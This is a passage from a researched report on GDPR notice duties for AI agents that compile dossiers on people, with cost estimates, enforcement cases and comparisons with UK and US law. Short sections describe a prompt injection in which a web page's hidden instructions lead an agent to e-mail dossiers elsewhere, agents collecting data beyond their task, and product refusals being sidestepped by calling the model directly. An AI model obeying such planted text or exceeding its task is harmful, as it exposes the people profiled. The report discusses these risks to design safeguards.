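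The totals depend heavily on the assumptions. The €3,078 for case B would fall to about €1,200 at Bulgaria's labor costs and rise to about €4,900 at Luxembourg's. If staff in case C spent a minute on every entry, the total would be about €37,000. French postage would add about €1,900, since a stamp printed online will cost €1.63 in 2027, according to The Connexion's *Sending letters and parcels in France will cost more from 2027*. Large senders can often get lower rates.

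The formula also leaves out the cost of writing and translating the notice and the cost of handling replies. Two weeks of writing and translation would cost about €2,800. If people objected at the 1.9% rate Bisnode saw, the sales firm would receive 950 objections, and spending five minutes on each would cost about another €2,800. A one-click objection link would avoid most of the second cost.

### Notice compared with research

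Researching 200 applicants costs $600 at the $3 per profile that Chen and colleagues' agent needed. It costs $3,200 or $20,000 at the $16 or $100 per person that Paleka and colleagues spent. Ignoring the exchange rate, notifying the applicants costs about as much as the $600 research, and notifying the bystanders as well costs about as much as the $3,200 research.

None of these prices fits case C, where each entry holds only a name, a job title and an employer. If an entry costs 30 cents, a tenth of the price of Chen and colleagues' profile, the list costs about €15,000 and sending notices raises that cost by two-thirds.

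These proportions are high because research has become cheap. When a dossier took about $2,200 of professional work, a €3 notice would have added almost nothing to the cost. As the price of research falls further, more companies will probably argue that notice costs too much relative to what they spent. But the price of the research is not a factor in the test of disproportionate effort, and a cheap dossier can harm someone as much as an expensive one.

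### Cheap to find, cheap to tell

An agent that can research people can usually find their contact details too, so one could argue that its users should rarely be able to claim that notice takes disproportionate effort.

For the applicants in case B, the argument is right. The e-mails cost €10 in total. The employer should do most of the checking anyway, because the GDPR requires accurate data and nobody should lose an interview over a page about someone else with the same name. The extra cost of notice is therefore well under €592.

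The argument is weaker for bystanders, because finding a J. Novak is much easier than confirming he is the right one. In Lermen and colleagues' experiment, about one in ten of the proposed matches between accounts was wrong. Matching pseudonymous accounts is harder than looking up someone with a known name and employer, so the error rate here is probably lower. But even if only 1% of the addresses in case C belonged to somebody else, 500 people would get a notice about another person.

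Checking would also be a serious expense for the provider in case A, if it owes notices at all. Spending ten minutes to confirm that it has found the right landlord costs €5.82, and a user may look up several people in one afternoon. The few euros a week that a user pays for an assistant can't cover that. Without the check, a provider with millions of users would send many notices to the wrong people.

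A skeptic could answer that a company unsure which Novak it has written about should delete the passage. I mostly agree, since doubt about someone's identity is a poor reason to keep the data without telling anyone. But deletion doesn't help the provider in case A much, because the user may already have read the answer.

It might seem cheapest to let the same agent send the notices. The AEPD describes a security rule of thumb called the Rule of 2, under which an agent working without human supervision should combine at most two of these three abilities:

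- It processes material from outside that nobody has vetted.
- It has access to sensitive information.
- It can act on its own, for example by sending e-mail.

A research agent that also sends notices has all three. A web page could contain hidden instructions for the agent to e-mail its dossiers to somebody else, and nobody can take back an e-mail. The AEPD recommends that a user expressly approve any mass sending of data, and that agents have "circuit breakers", which stop them when they attempt something unusual such as a mass exchange of information. It is safer for the agent to draft the notices, a person to approve the batch and an ordinary mail program to send them. That adds little to the cost of case C, but the system is then not fully automatic.

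### When the notice reaches the wrong person

Suppose the agent in case B finds an applicant's address at her current employer, and the company sends the notice there instead of to the private address on her CV. Her manager reads the shared inbox and learns that she has applied for another job. She may lose a promotion even though the company has disclosed nothing from the dossier. If the page were attached, the manager would also see the doubts the agent raised about her.

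Namesakes cause two kinds of mistake. In the first, the dossier describes the right person, but the notice goes to someone else with the same name. In the second, the notice goes to the right applicant, but the agent has mixed a namesake's history into her dossier. If she opens the attachment and reads about another woman's bankruptcy, the company has disclosed that woman's data. But she can also tell the company about the mistake, which nobody else was likely to notice.

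A notice that discloses someone's personal data to the wrong person is a personal data breach under the GDPR. The controller must report it to the supervisory authority, within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the person whose data it disclosed.

Controllers can avoid most of this by splitting the notice in two. The first message gives the general information and no details from the dossier. The person can then ask for the dossier and receive it after proving who she is. The Working Party makes a similar distinction for information given orally. A controller can give general Article 14 information without an identity check, but must verify someone's identity before telling her about data she has requested.

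How much the first message can reveal depends on the case. The sales firm does no harm by telling the wrong J. Novak that it keeps a list of people who buy office software. But a misdirected "You applied to us for a job" would reveal the application to a stranger, so the employer should send that message only to the address the applicant gave. If the applicant has confirmed that address, for instance by replying to an earlier e-mail, the employer can reasonably attach the page as well, as the model notice does.

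When the agent has found several addresses for a person, it should first use one that she gave the controller, then one that she publishes for professional contact. An address that the agent guessed from the pattern of a company's other e-mail addresses should come last, and only for notices that would be harmless if someone else received them.

### Spam rules and messages that look like fraud

The ePrivacy Directive, an EU law on electronic communications, generally requires consent before a company sends marketing e-mails to individuals, with an exception for existing customers. Some countries apply the rule to business addresses too. An Article 14 notice isn't marketing if it contains only the notice. If the sales firm in case C adds a discount code to its 46,000 notices, they may become unlawful advertisements.

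The Working Party recommends that a controller announce changes to its privacy notice in a message devoted to them, without marketing. The same approach makes sense for a first notice. A sales team will find this strange, because the notice may be the only e-mail the firm can lawfully send to many people on the list without their consent. In that case, the firm might reasonably reconsider whether it needs the list.

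Lawful notices can still end up in spam folders, because mail services treat a sudden burst of tens of thousands of nearly identical messages from one sender as a sign of spam. Spreading 46,000 e-mails over 20 working days means sending 2,300 a day, and still meets the one-month limit if the firm starts as soon as the agent finishes.

People who see the message may take it for fraud. An unknown company writes that it holds information about them, mentions their employer and asks them to click a link, much as a phishing e-mail does. Many employees have been trained to delete such messages. A text message with a link would look even more suspicious, so the mobile numbers Bisnode held were less useful than they seem.

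A few precautions help:

- Put the main points in the body of the e-mail, so that nobody has to click to learn them.
- Send it from the company's normal domain, and publish the same text on a page that people can find by typing the company's address.
- Give a name and a telephone number.
- Don't ask for a password or payment, or send strangers an attachment.

The last precaution conflicts with attaching the dossier, though less so for applicants, who expect to hear from the company. In the longer term, criminals may imitate real notices once people are used to getting them, because an e-mail that says "an AI has compiled a file on you" is likely to get people to click.

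### What a public notice should contain

Under the EDPB's draft guidelines on scraping, the public notice that must replace individual notice should include everything Article 14 requires, identify the sources precisely and state whether they are publicly accessible. If a complete list of sources would take disproportionate effort, the controller should list as many as it can, describe the types it left out and explain why.

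Hengesbaugh, in *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR*, thinks that parts of the guidelines would also apply to scraping for purposes other than AI training, such as marketing, so the guidelines are a sensible template for the sales firm. If the firm bought its list instead, the EDPB would recommend linking to the seller's website and explaining how the seller collected the data.

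For data from online sources, the notice should also describe the crawler, the program that collected the pages. The EDPB doesn't specify which details to include. Useful ones would be the name the agent gives to websites, the network addresses it uses, and whether it obeys robots.txt, a file that tells automated visitors which pages to avoid. Someone with a website could then check its visitor records for the agent. This fails if the agent browses like an ordinary visitor, as some do.

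The EDPB's advice to publish the addresses of scraped pages in a searchable form suits a training set of millions of pages, but following it for dossiers could harm the people they describe. The address of a profile page often contains a person's name, so an employer that published its source log for case B would be publishing a list of its applicants. The employer should publish the names of the websites and give the full addresses only to the person concerned.

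The EDPB also suggests that the controller publish its risk assessment. Few people read the privacy pages of companies they have never heard of, so a journalist, a regulator or a campaign group is more likely to find a public notice than the people it concerns are.

### Look-up pages, objection lists and deletion

A look-up page lets people ask whether a company holds data about them. It's a useful addition to a public notice, but a careless version would let anybody type in a neighbor's name and learn that a dossier exists. The page should handle this the way websites handle forgotten passwords, by showing the same reply to every request and sending the actual answer only to the e-mail address on file.

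A look-up page works for people whose address the company already has, but they should have received an individual notice anyway. The several thousand people in case C without contact details would instead have to prove who they are, which means giving more data to a company they may not trust. The page therefore helps least where the law allows a public notice instead of an individual one.

An objection list works only if the software checks new targets against it before each run. In case C, people can object to direct marketing without giving reasons, and the firm must then stop using their data for that purpose. The list should hold as little data as possible, such as a coded version of an e-mail address. A name alone isn't enough, because one Jan Novak's objection would either block everyone else with that name or fail to identify him.

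People also have to object to each company separately, and agents make it easy for thousands of companies to compile lists. A shared register would be better, like the single platform California runs for requests to data brokers. The EDPB notes that people find it hard to keep their data away from scrapers even if they know about them, so a single objection covering many companies would help them much more than separate ones.

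Quick deletion suits bystanders but protects applicants much less. If the employer in case B rejected someone on March 8 and deleted her page the next day, she couldn't find out whether the agent had confused her with somebody else. The employer should keep pages about people affected by a decision long enough for them to challenge the decision, and restrict who can open the pages in the meantime.

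### Agents that decline

If an agent refuses to profile a private person, there is no dossier to notify anyone about, but refusals can be easy to avoid. Gemini 2.5 Pro's research agent refused all of Chen and colleagues' requests, yet the researchers' own agent, which used the same model, profiled people. The refusals probably depended on the product built around the model, so a developer could avoid them by using the model directly.

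A provider could instead refuse requests based on who the target is, but the agent often can't tell whether a name belongs to a private citizen or a minister until it has searched. Refusing to provide certain kinds of information, such as home addresses and family relationships, is more practical, and the woman in case A could still ask who owns the flat. The tenants' rights group with a legitimate reason to find a landlord's address would have to search the property register without the agent's help.

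A limit on the number of names would catch different users. An agent could pause after 50 names, ask what the research is for and require the user to set up notices before it continued. This would stop the companies in cases B and C from overlooking their duty and barely affect private users. A dishonest company could split the job among several accounts, but it could no longer say that it hadn't thought about notice.

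Companies that deploy agents can set their own limits. The AEPD recommends listing the services an agent may use and adding circuit breakers that stop it when it accesses data on a mass scale. The employer in case B could allow professional networks and block everything else. It should put the block in the software that fetches the pages, because *PrivacyPeek* found that agents often take in data outside their task, and an instruction in the prompt works only if the model follows it.

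None of these limits applies to someone who runs open-source software at home. A refusal also leaves some data behind. When an assistant declines to look into the landlord in case A, his name and the woman's question about him remain in the chat history, and the provider may keep them in its logs.

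## What has happened to those who gave no notice

A company that doesn't notify people may never be caught, because the people who could complain don't know it has researched them. European authorities have caught several such companies, usually after someone requested their data or a journalist found the file. None of those cases involved an AI agent, but the companies collected information about people in ways that agents now make easy.

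### How a missing notice comes to light

Article 15 of the GDPR lets anyone ask a controller whether it holds data about them. If it does, the controller must provide a copy and any information it has about the source, normally within a month. A rejected applicant in case B knows which company to ask, but the landlord in case A would have to guess which AI provider a stranger had used.

Access requests work only if the controller answers them properly. One woman in France needed seven letters and more than four months to get a reply from Clearview AI, the facial-recognition company, according to the CNIL's *Restricted Committee Deliberation No. SAN-2022-019 of 17 October 2022 concerning CLEARVIEW AI* (2022). Even then, the reply lacked most of the information Article 15 requires. An honest controller can also miss a dossier. The employer in case B might search its recruitment system and overlook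 a page in a recruiter's private AI account. If the employer has already deleted the page, it can truthfully answer that it holds nothing.

Some people find out when a company uses their data. The CNIL's *Data scraping* (2024) explains that many people complained to the CNIL after they were contacted by customers of KASPR, a French firm that sells business contact details. The sales firm in case C would risk similar complaints with every offer it sent to someone it had not notified. The employer in case B runs less risk, because a rejection letter reveals nothing about the agent.

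Journalists have exposed the more scandalous files, but few would take an interest in a recruiter's notes on 200 engineers. In May 2019, several media outlets reported that the agrochemical company Monsanto kept a file on more than 200 politicians, journalists, activists, scientists and farmers. Seven of the people in it complained to the CNIL, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines. Press reports also prompted Italy's investigation of Clearview.

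Authorities can also investigate without a complaint. In 2026, 25 of them are checking whether controllers meet their duties to inform people, according to the EDPB's *CEF 2026* (2026). Some are only gathering facts, though they may follow up with enforcement. The EDPB will publish a joint report. Brandenburg's authority is concentrating on recruitment agencies, whose work resembles case B. Budgets limit how much authorities can investigate. The Dutch authority has about €53.5 million for 2026 and says it needs €69 million, according to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA sets its course for 2026-2028 with three strategic priorities* (2026).

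Agents could make it easier for authorities to find those who gave no notice. A recruiter who looks people up by hand leaves few traces, but an agent provider's logs may show which customer researched whom, and when. Authorities can demand information from processors as well as controllers, so inspecting one provider could reveal hundreds of customers who never sent a notice. This works only while the provider still has the logs, and the GDPR limits how long it can keep them.

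### The sanctions and their limits

Under Article 83(5) of the GDPR, a company that breaches people's rights, including the right to notice, can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The authority must set an amount that is effective, proportionate and dissuasive. The fine goes to the state, so the people who received no notice get none of it.

An authority can also order a company to inform people, stop collecting data or delete what it has. In France, the CNIL can add a penalty of up to €100,000 for each day of delay. Orders help the people concerned more directly than fines do, but after a deletion those people may never learn what the file contained or who used it. The CNIL partly makes up for this by publishing decisions, including the one on Clearview, which it published to tell people about a system most had never heard of. After two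 years, the published version no longer names the company.

Article 82 of the GDPR allows people to claim compensation, including for distress. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), a man objected that Austria's postal company had used an algorithm to infer his political leanings. The Court of Justice held that a breach does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation. The claimant has to prove damage, although it need not be serious. Someone whose only complaint is the lack of notice will therefore rarely win anything. A job applicant might have a claim if she lost an interview because of a mistake in the dossier that she could have corrected, but she would need the dossier to prove it.

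British courts may set a higher bar for compensation. More than 400 police officers are claiming compensation because a pension administrator, Equiniti, sent their benefit statements to outdated addresses. Law360's *Equiniti Says Police Data Claims Too Trivial To Merit Damages* reports that Equiniti has asked the UK Supreme Court to rule that trivial breaches don't merit compensation. Lawyers think a ruling for the officers could make mass claims possible again, according to Law360's *Justices To Test Damages Threshold In Data Privacy Claims*. The case also matters to companies that do send notices, since sending a notice to an old address is the same kind of mistake.

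### Monsanto's file

Among the decided cases, Monsanto's file most resembles a set of dossiers on named people. Monsanto hired the public-relations firm FleishmanHillard to defend its interests in the European debate on the weedkiller glyphosate, and this led to the file's creation in 2016. BloombergQuint's *Monsanto Fined For Illegally Keeping Tabs on Politicians, Media* reports that the work continued until 2019 and that, according to the CNIL, Monsanto stopped only because the media had revealed the file.

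In July 2021, the CNIL fined Monsanto €400,000. Enforcement Tracker lists breaches of Article 14 and of Article 28, which requires a proper contract with a processor, but none of the rules on legal basis, so the missing notices were central to the case. Guérin-François writes in *A file for lobbying purposes* that the case raises the question of how a company's legitimate interest relates to its duty to inform people. A company can have a legitimate interest in keeping a file and still have to tell the people in it.

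The employer in case B would be in a similar position. An outside firm did Monsanto's research, but Monsanto paid the fine. A spokesman for Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, said that the CNIL had found no illegal lobbying, but this did not excuse Monsanto from notifying people.

### KASPR

KASPR's Chrome extension shows customers the work contact details of people whose LinkedIn profiles they visit. KASPR had built a database of about 160 million contacts from LinkedIn and other sources, such as registries of website owners. The CNIL held that KASPR had acted unlawfully by collecting details that people had chosen to show only to their own contacts and their contacts' contacts.

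KASPR began to notify people only in 2022, four years after it launched the extension, with an e-mail in English that included a link for objecting. The CNIL objected to the delay and to the language, because a notice only in English did not give people transparent and comprehensible information. When people asked where KASPR had found their details, it told them only that the sources were publicly accessible. The CNIL held that KASPR should have named the sources it knew, which it listed in its privacy policy, even if it could not trace where each person's details came from.

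On December 5, 2024, the CNIL fined KASPR €240,000 for these breaches, the unlawful collection and excessive storage. It also ordered the company to do the following by June 18, 2025:

- Inform people in a language they understand.
- Answer access requests with everything it knew about its sources.
- Stop renewing the storage period automatically.
- Delete the details that people had restricted. If it couldn't tell which these were, it had to inform the people concerned within three months and use the data for nothing else.

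KASPR chose to delete its whole database and stop collecting from LinkedIn, according to the CNIL's *Closure of the order issued against KASPR* (2026). The company now provides its information in all the EU's official languages. The CNIL closed the case in March 2026 without charging the €10,000 a day it had threatened for delay.

The fine came to about 0.15 cents per contact, while Monsanto was fined almost €2,000 for each person in its file. At five cents each, e-mails to all 160 million contacts would have cost €8 million, about 33 times the fine. In *Bisnode*, too, the order to notify could have cost far more than the fine. The sales firm in case C should therefore worry less about a fine than about losing the use of a list it had paid to compile.

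### Clearview AI in the EU

Clearview collects pictures of faces from millions of websites, including social networks, employers' staff pages, blogs and online videos. The CNIL found that Clearview collected images of children as well as adults, and excluded only a few hundred pornographic sites. Clearview computes a numerical description of each face. A customer uploads a photograph and receives matching pictures with the addresses of the pages they came from, and sometimes the place where they were taken.

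Four EU authorities have fined Clearview AI. The table's sources are the CNIL's decision for France, the EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2022) for Italy, the EDPB's *Hellenic DPA fines Clearview AI 20 million euros* (2022) for Greece, and the EDPB's summary of the Dutch decision.

| Country and date | What started the case | Finding on notice | Fine | Main orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, February 2022 | Press reports, then complaints | Breach of Articles 13 and 14 | €20 million | Stop collecting, delete the data, appoint an EU representative |
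| Greece, July 2022 | One person's access request | Breach of Article 14 | €20 million | Stop collecting, delete the data, answer the request |
| France, October 2022 | Complaints about access and erasure | None under Article 14 | €20 million | Stop collecting without a legal basis, delete the data |
| Netherlands, May 2024 | The authority's own inquiry and several complaints | Breach of Article 14(1) and (2) | €30.5 million | Four orders to end the breaches, with penalties |

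These amounts show little about how large a fine for missing notice alone would be, because the authorities also found that Clearview had no legal basis for its work and was processing biometric data, which the GDPR specially protects. Notice would not have made the database lawful. The Greek case shows how far a single access request can reach, because the complainant, represented by the organization Homo Digitalis, also asked the authority to examine the company's practices as a whole.

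Clearview has apparently not carried out the orders. It had two months to prove to the CNIL that it had complied, but sent nothing. The EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2023) reports that the CNIL imposed another €5.2 million penalty in April 2023. That equals 52 days at the €100,000 a day the CNIL had threatened. According to the Library of Congress' *Netherlands* (2024), the Dutch orders would effectively require the company to stop its current operations in the EU.

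The campaign group noyb, led by Max Schrems, puts Clearview's EU fines at roughly €100 million. It says that Clearview ignores the decisions without having challenged them, and that the authorities have found no way to enforce them. *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (The Star, 2025) reports noyb's claim that the company has not paid. Noyb is a complainant and so not neutral, but the growth of the database supports its account. The CNIL counted more than 20 billion images in 2022, the Dutch authority counted more than 30 billion according to Hunton's *Dutch Regulator Fines Clearview AI 30.5 Million Euros* (2024), and noyb says Clearview now claims more than 60 billion. These are worldwide totals, so they don't show how many of the new images are of Europeans.

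Clearview can ignore the orders because, unlike the French company KASPR, it has no establishment in the EU. Authorities and campaigners have therefore turned to the people who run Clearview. The Dutch authority said it was considering whether to hold the directors personally responsible, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands' DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million and may impose penalties* (2024). In October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers in Austria, where some GDPR breaches are crimes. The managers could face prison, particularly if they travel to Europe.

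### The British ruling on jurisdiction

In May 2022, the ICO fined Clearview £7.5 million and issued an enforcement notice. Clearview appealed, and in 2023 a tribunal found that the ICO had no jurisdiction over it. On October 6, 2025, the Upper Tribunal upheld three of the ICO's four grounds of appeal. It held that Clearview's processing is related to monitoring the behavior of people in the UK, and that serving foreign police and government agencies does not exempt it, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The case was to go back to the lower tribunal to decide whether the fine and notice were justified.

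Clearview got permission to appeal, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from October 19 to 21, 2026. Clearview argues that its technology does not monitor behavior and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). According to Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, the judges must also decide whether it is enough that Clearview's customers do the monitoring. A charity that intervened on the ICO's side, Privacy International, argues that a private company cannot claim the immunity of the governments it serves. The court had apparently not ruled by early December.

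The customers' role matters most for agents. If a company outside the UK falls under UK law because its customers use its product to monitor people, the same argument could apply to an American agent provider whose users research people in Britain.

The CNIL's 2022 decision went further. It treated each search result as a profile of someone's behavior, partly because posting pictures online is itself behavior, and noted that repeated searches show how the profile changes. It concluded that even a one-off search that opens such a profile amounts to monitoring. An agent's dossier contains far more about behavior than a page of matching photographs. But unlike most agents, Clearview gathers its material before anyone searches. The CNIL also quoted the EDPB's view that online collection does not automatically count as monitoring, so a provider could still argue that a single query about a landlord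 is not monitoring.

### What authorities have done about agents

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. On December 4, 2026, it announced that it had raised critical concerns about AI agents with several of these companies (*DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model*, 2026).

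Users can connect an agent to their e-mail or direct messages. The DPC worries about the third parties who write to these users. They probably don't know that an agent may read their messages. An agent with this access could build a dossier on someone from private messages that no web search would find.

Several companies had planned to train their models on data that agents and similar tools extracted from private messages. After what it calls extensive engagement, the DPC obtained commitments that they will not do this. Several also committed not to train on specially protected data, such as health data. The DPC says it will check that the companies keep their promises and will take further action where necessary. It does not name the companies or mention any fine.

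The commitments cover training, and the DPC does not say that anyone must notify the third parties. It reminds people that they can opt out of training, but someone who doesn't know about the agent has no reason to look for the setting. The commitments may make a notice less likely, because a provider that doesn't train on the messages can more easily claim to be a mere processor. The third parties are still better off, since nobody trains a model on their messages.

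The Data Protection Commission (DPC) prefers to settle such matters before a product is on the market. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), its September report on its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025, describes a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, through which it influences the design of products at an early stage. The DPC reports a significant increase in such contacts, partly because of generative AI. One such contact can change a product for millions of people, which a fine years later cannot do. But the process produces no ruling that others can rely on, and an employer that only uses an agent is unlikely to have taken part.

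On February 12, 2026, the Dutch authority warned about OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and similar systems. Users give OpenClaw full access to their computers, including e-mail and files. The authority warned of data breaches, account takeovers and unauthorized remote access, according to PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags open source AI agents as a Trojan horse* (2026). These security risks fall mainly on the user, but a stolen mailbox also exposes everyone who has written to it. Two weeks later, the UK's Information Commissioner, John Edwards, called agentic AI an upcoming problem, according to Hersey's *Agentic AI a future problem, says UK data protection commissioner* (2026).

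None of the Irish commitments, the Dutch warning, or the Spanish and British reports on agents includes a penalty for failing to give an Article 14 notice about an agent's research. A smaller case may have gone unnoticed, since authorities don't publish every decision.

An authority could bring such a case under existing law. It could treat the employer in case B as the CNIL treated Monsanto, and the sales firm in case C as the CNIL treated KASPR. Case A is harder because the authority would first have to establish that the provider is a controller. The first penalty will therefore probably fall on a company that used an agent rather than one that sells them, and it could well result from the 2026 checks on recruitment agencies.

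## How other countries handle it

Under Article 14 of the EU's GDPR, a company can research someone first and tell them up to a month later. An American employer that orders a background report must ask the person's permission beforehand, while most South Korean companies have to tell the person only if asked. India's data-protection law does not apply to information that people have published about themselves.

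### The United Kingdom

The UK's version of Article 14 began as a copy of the European one, but section 77 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* rewrote some of the exemptions. That section took effect on February 5, 2026. All the Act's data-protection provisions are now in force, according to the ICO's *Supplying information*.

The European text lets a controller skip individual notice that would take disproportionate effort, "in particular" when it processes data for archiving, research or statistics. The British text drops that phrase and makes disproportionate effort a separate ground for skipping notice. Whether the effort is disproportionate depends, "among other things", on the number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards. The UK has moved these factors into the article itself from recital 62, which guides courts but does not bind them. As in the EU, a controller that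 skips individual notice must still give public notice.

A British judge would therefore find it hard to follow Poland's Supreme Administrative Court, which held in *Bisnode* that scale is irrelevant and that the exemption does not serve commercial aims. The British list omits the effect on people who never find out, which the EDPB weighs against the effort of notifying them. But the words "among other things" allow a judge to consider that effect, and effort can only be disproportionate to something. Even so, a company with millions of old records can argue for the exemption more easily in Britain than in Poland.

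The new wording makes little difference to cases B and C, because e-mailing people whose addresses are on file takes little effort under either text.

The Act also relaxed Article 13 for researchers. A scientist who wants to reuse answers from her agent's interviews in a new study can now publish a notice about the reuse instead of telling the interviewees, if telling them would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The EU's Digital Omnibus contains a similar proposal.

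### Permission first in the United States

No federal law in the United States gives companies a general duty to notify the people they research. Many states have privacy laws, but these mostly let people ask for their data, and nearly all exclude job applicants.

The American rules closest to Article 14 are in the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which Congress passed in 1970. Its sponsor, Senator William Proxmire, told the Senate about a company that held files on 45 million people. The files covered drinking, marital quarrels and adultery, and much of their content came from conversations with neighbors. Kistler and Bhaumik's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026) recounts this history and sets out the law's main terms.

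A consumer report is any communication by a consumer reporting agency that bears on someone's creditworthiness, character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life, if it helps to decide whether that person gets credit, insurance or a job. A consumer reporting agency is anyone who, for a fee, regularly assembles or evaluates such information to supply reports to others. An employer that wants a report has to go through these steps:

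1. It tells the applicant, in a document that contains nothing else, that it will obtain a report, and she gives written permission.
2. It certifies to the agency that it has done this, that it will follow the later steps and that it will not use the report to discriminate unlawfully.
3. Before it rejects her because of the report, it sends her a copy and a summary of her rights. She can dispute mistakes with the agency, which must investigate.
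4. After it rejects her, it sends a second notice that names the agency and explains how to get a free copy and dispute the report.

The Act does not say how long the employer must wait between the copy and the rejection. Five business days is common.

This sequence gives an applicant more than Article 14 does. She hears about the report before anyone compiles it, and she sees the report itself instead of a list of categories. She also sees it while the employer can still change its decision, which is when seeing it is most useful, because dossiers often contain mistakes. She can refuse permission for the report, but an employer can generally drop her if she does.

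The FCRA is also easier for individuals to enforce. A person can claim between $100 and $1,000 for each willful violation without proving harm, whereas in the EU she would have to prove damage. If an employer willfully skipped the disclosure for 200 applicants, those applicants could together claim up to $200,000, plus any punitive damages.

However, the FCRA covers far fewer dossiers than Article 14. It does not help the people on the sales firm's list in case C, because a decision to offer somebody office software is not a decision about credit, insurance or a job. It also does not help bystanders mentioned in a report.

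Under the FCRA, neither the woman in case A nor the company that runs her assistant would have to notify the landlord. If the landlord ordered a report on her and turned her down because of it, he would have to tell her. The FCRA thus requires notice to the person who needs something from the other side. This avoids the problem under Article 14 of a notice exposing a tenant to her landlord.

### The lawsuit against Eightfold AI

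Eightfold AI, a company in California, sells software that ranks job applicants for employers such as Microsoft and PayPal. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued it on January 20, 2026, in a proposed class action. They claim that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency and has ignored the FCRA and a similar California law.

Kistler has about 19 years' experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied for two senior product jobs at PayPal, through a web address that included Eightfold's name, and got no interview. She says she received no separate disclosure and no copy of any report.

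According to the plaintiffs, Eightfold's software compares an applicant's CV with the job description and calculates further features, such as the overlap in skills and the likelihood that the applicant would join a company of that kind. It combines these into a Match Score from 0 to 5, in half-point steps. The plaintiffs allege that employers typically review only the highly ranked applicants.

The dispute is largely about where the data come from. Kistler and Bhaumik allege that Eightfold draws on social media profiles, location data and device tracking. They say its privacy policy names LinkedIn, GitHub and the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow as sources. Eightfold disputes the allegation, Fortune (2026) reported. It says its platform "operates on data intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers". It also says it does not scrape social media, according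 to Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026).

Kistler received no notice, so she does not know what information Eightfold held about her. Her lawyers make that part of the claim "upon information and belief", a phrase plaintiffs use for facts they suspect but have not seen.

In April, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. It argues that the FCRA does not cover the software it makes, which employers build into their own systems for internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard the arguments on August 4. The law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026) reported some weeks later that she had not ruled, and she apparently still had not by early December.

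An older case helps Eightfold. In *Sweet v. LinkedIn*, a federal magistrate judge in the same district considered a LinkedIn feature that showed employers people who had worked with a candidate. Mintz's *California District Court Holds That LinkedIn's "Reference Searches" Function Is Not a Consumer Report* (2015) describes the ruling as an attempt to fit an old statute to new technology. It counted in LinkedIn's favor that members had entered their own employment histories. The FCRA exempts information that comes only from dealings between the person and whoever supplies the report, and Epstein Becker Green expects the judge to consider that exemption in the Eightfold case too.

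In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, sided with the applicants. It published guidance under which a company that scores workers could be a consumer reporting agency if it uses data from other employers or public sources. The Trump administration withdrew the guidance in 2025, but the statute has not changed and the court has to interpret it.

The court's reasoning will matter more to providers of web research agents than who wins. If Eightfold wins because its software only analyzes what applicants and employers supply, the ruling will not help a provider whose agent reads the open web. If it wins because employers use the software internally, agent providers can make the same argument. If it loses, employers would have to treat such scores as consumer reports, which require a separate disclosure, permission and both later notices, as the law firm ZwillGen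 explains.

### When the employer does the research itself

The FCRA applies only when an outside agency compiles the information. A recruiter who searches for an applicant's name owes her no notice, and the same is probably true if the recruiter runs an open-source agent on the company's own computers. The GDPR has the opposite gap, because its duty to notify is clearest when a company does its own research. The FCRA's gap also gives employers a reason to do the research in-house, where no agency has a duty to check that it is accurate.

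In California, an employer that looks up court records about an applicant without using an agency must generally give the applicant a copy within seven days, unless the applicant has waived that right. The rule does not cover blogs or social media.

Several U.S. states have begun to require employers to tell applicants about AI, and Epstein Becker Green lists the main laws. Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring, but the state withdrew its proposed rules on what the notice must contain. Connecticut's law, which applies from October 2027, requires the notice to include the product's name, the types of personal data it analyzes and how it assesses them. Colorado's new law and California's rules on automated decisions both take effect on January 1, 2027.

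Notices under these laws describe a tool, so the company in case B could send all 200 applicants the same text. An applicant would learn that an agent had researched her but not that it had found somebody else's bankruptcy.

### California's register and deletion platform

The California Consumer Privacy Act covers job applicants, unlike most state privacy laws. But its definition of personal information excludes publicly available information and truthful information about a matter of public concern. Publicly available information includes government records, material that a company reasonably believes the person or widely distributed media have made public, and facts that the person told somebody without limiting them to a specific audience.

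A job title copied from a website is personal data under the GDPR but usually not in California, where the employer in case B therefore owes its applicants no notice about most of the pages its agent reads. But in 2022 the state's attorney general took the view that an inference a company uses to profile someone is personal information, even if it is drawn from public facts. So an applicant could request the agent's conclusions about her, though not necessarily the pages they came from.

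California has a separate system for data brokers, which are businesses that knowingly collect and sell personal information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. Brokers must register every year with the California Privacy Protection Agency, which publishes the list. Since January 2026, residents have been able to send one deletion request to all registered brokers through the agency's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP).

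A resident confirms that she lives in California and enters identifying details, such as her name, e-mail addresses and telephone numbers. Since August 1, 2026, brokers have had to check the platform at least every 45 days, compare the requests with their records and delete any matching data, including inferences. They must also delete any data about her that they collect later. A broker that ignores a request risks a fine of $200 a day.

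DROP avoids the problem the Court of Justice described in *Bara*, because a resident can have her files deleted without knowing which brokers hold them. But deletion also removes the evidence of any error that has already harmed her.

The platform is poorly suited to agents. Brokers may keep publicly available information, which is most of what an agent collects. The sales firm in case C is not a broker as long as it uses its list only for its own marketing. An agent that researches people on demand can also write a new dossier the day after a broker deletes the old one.

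### South Korea

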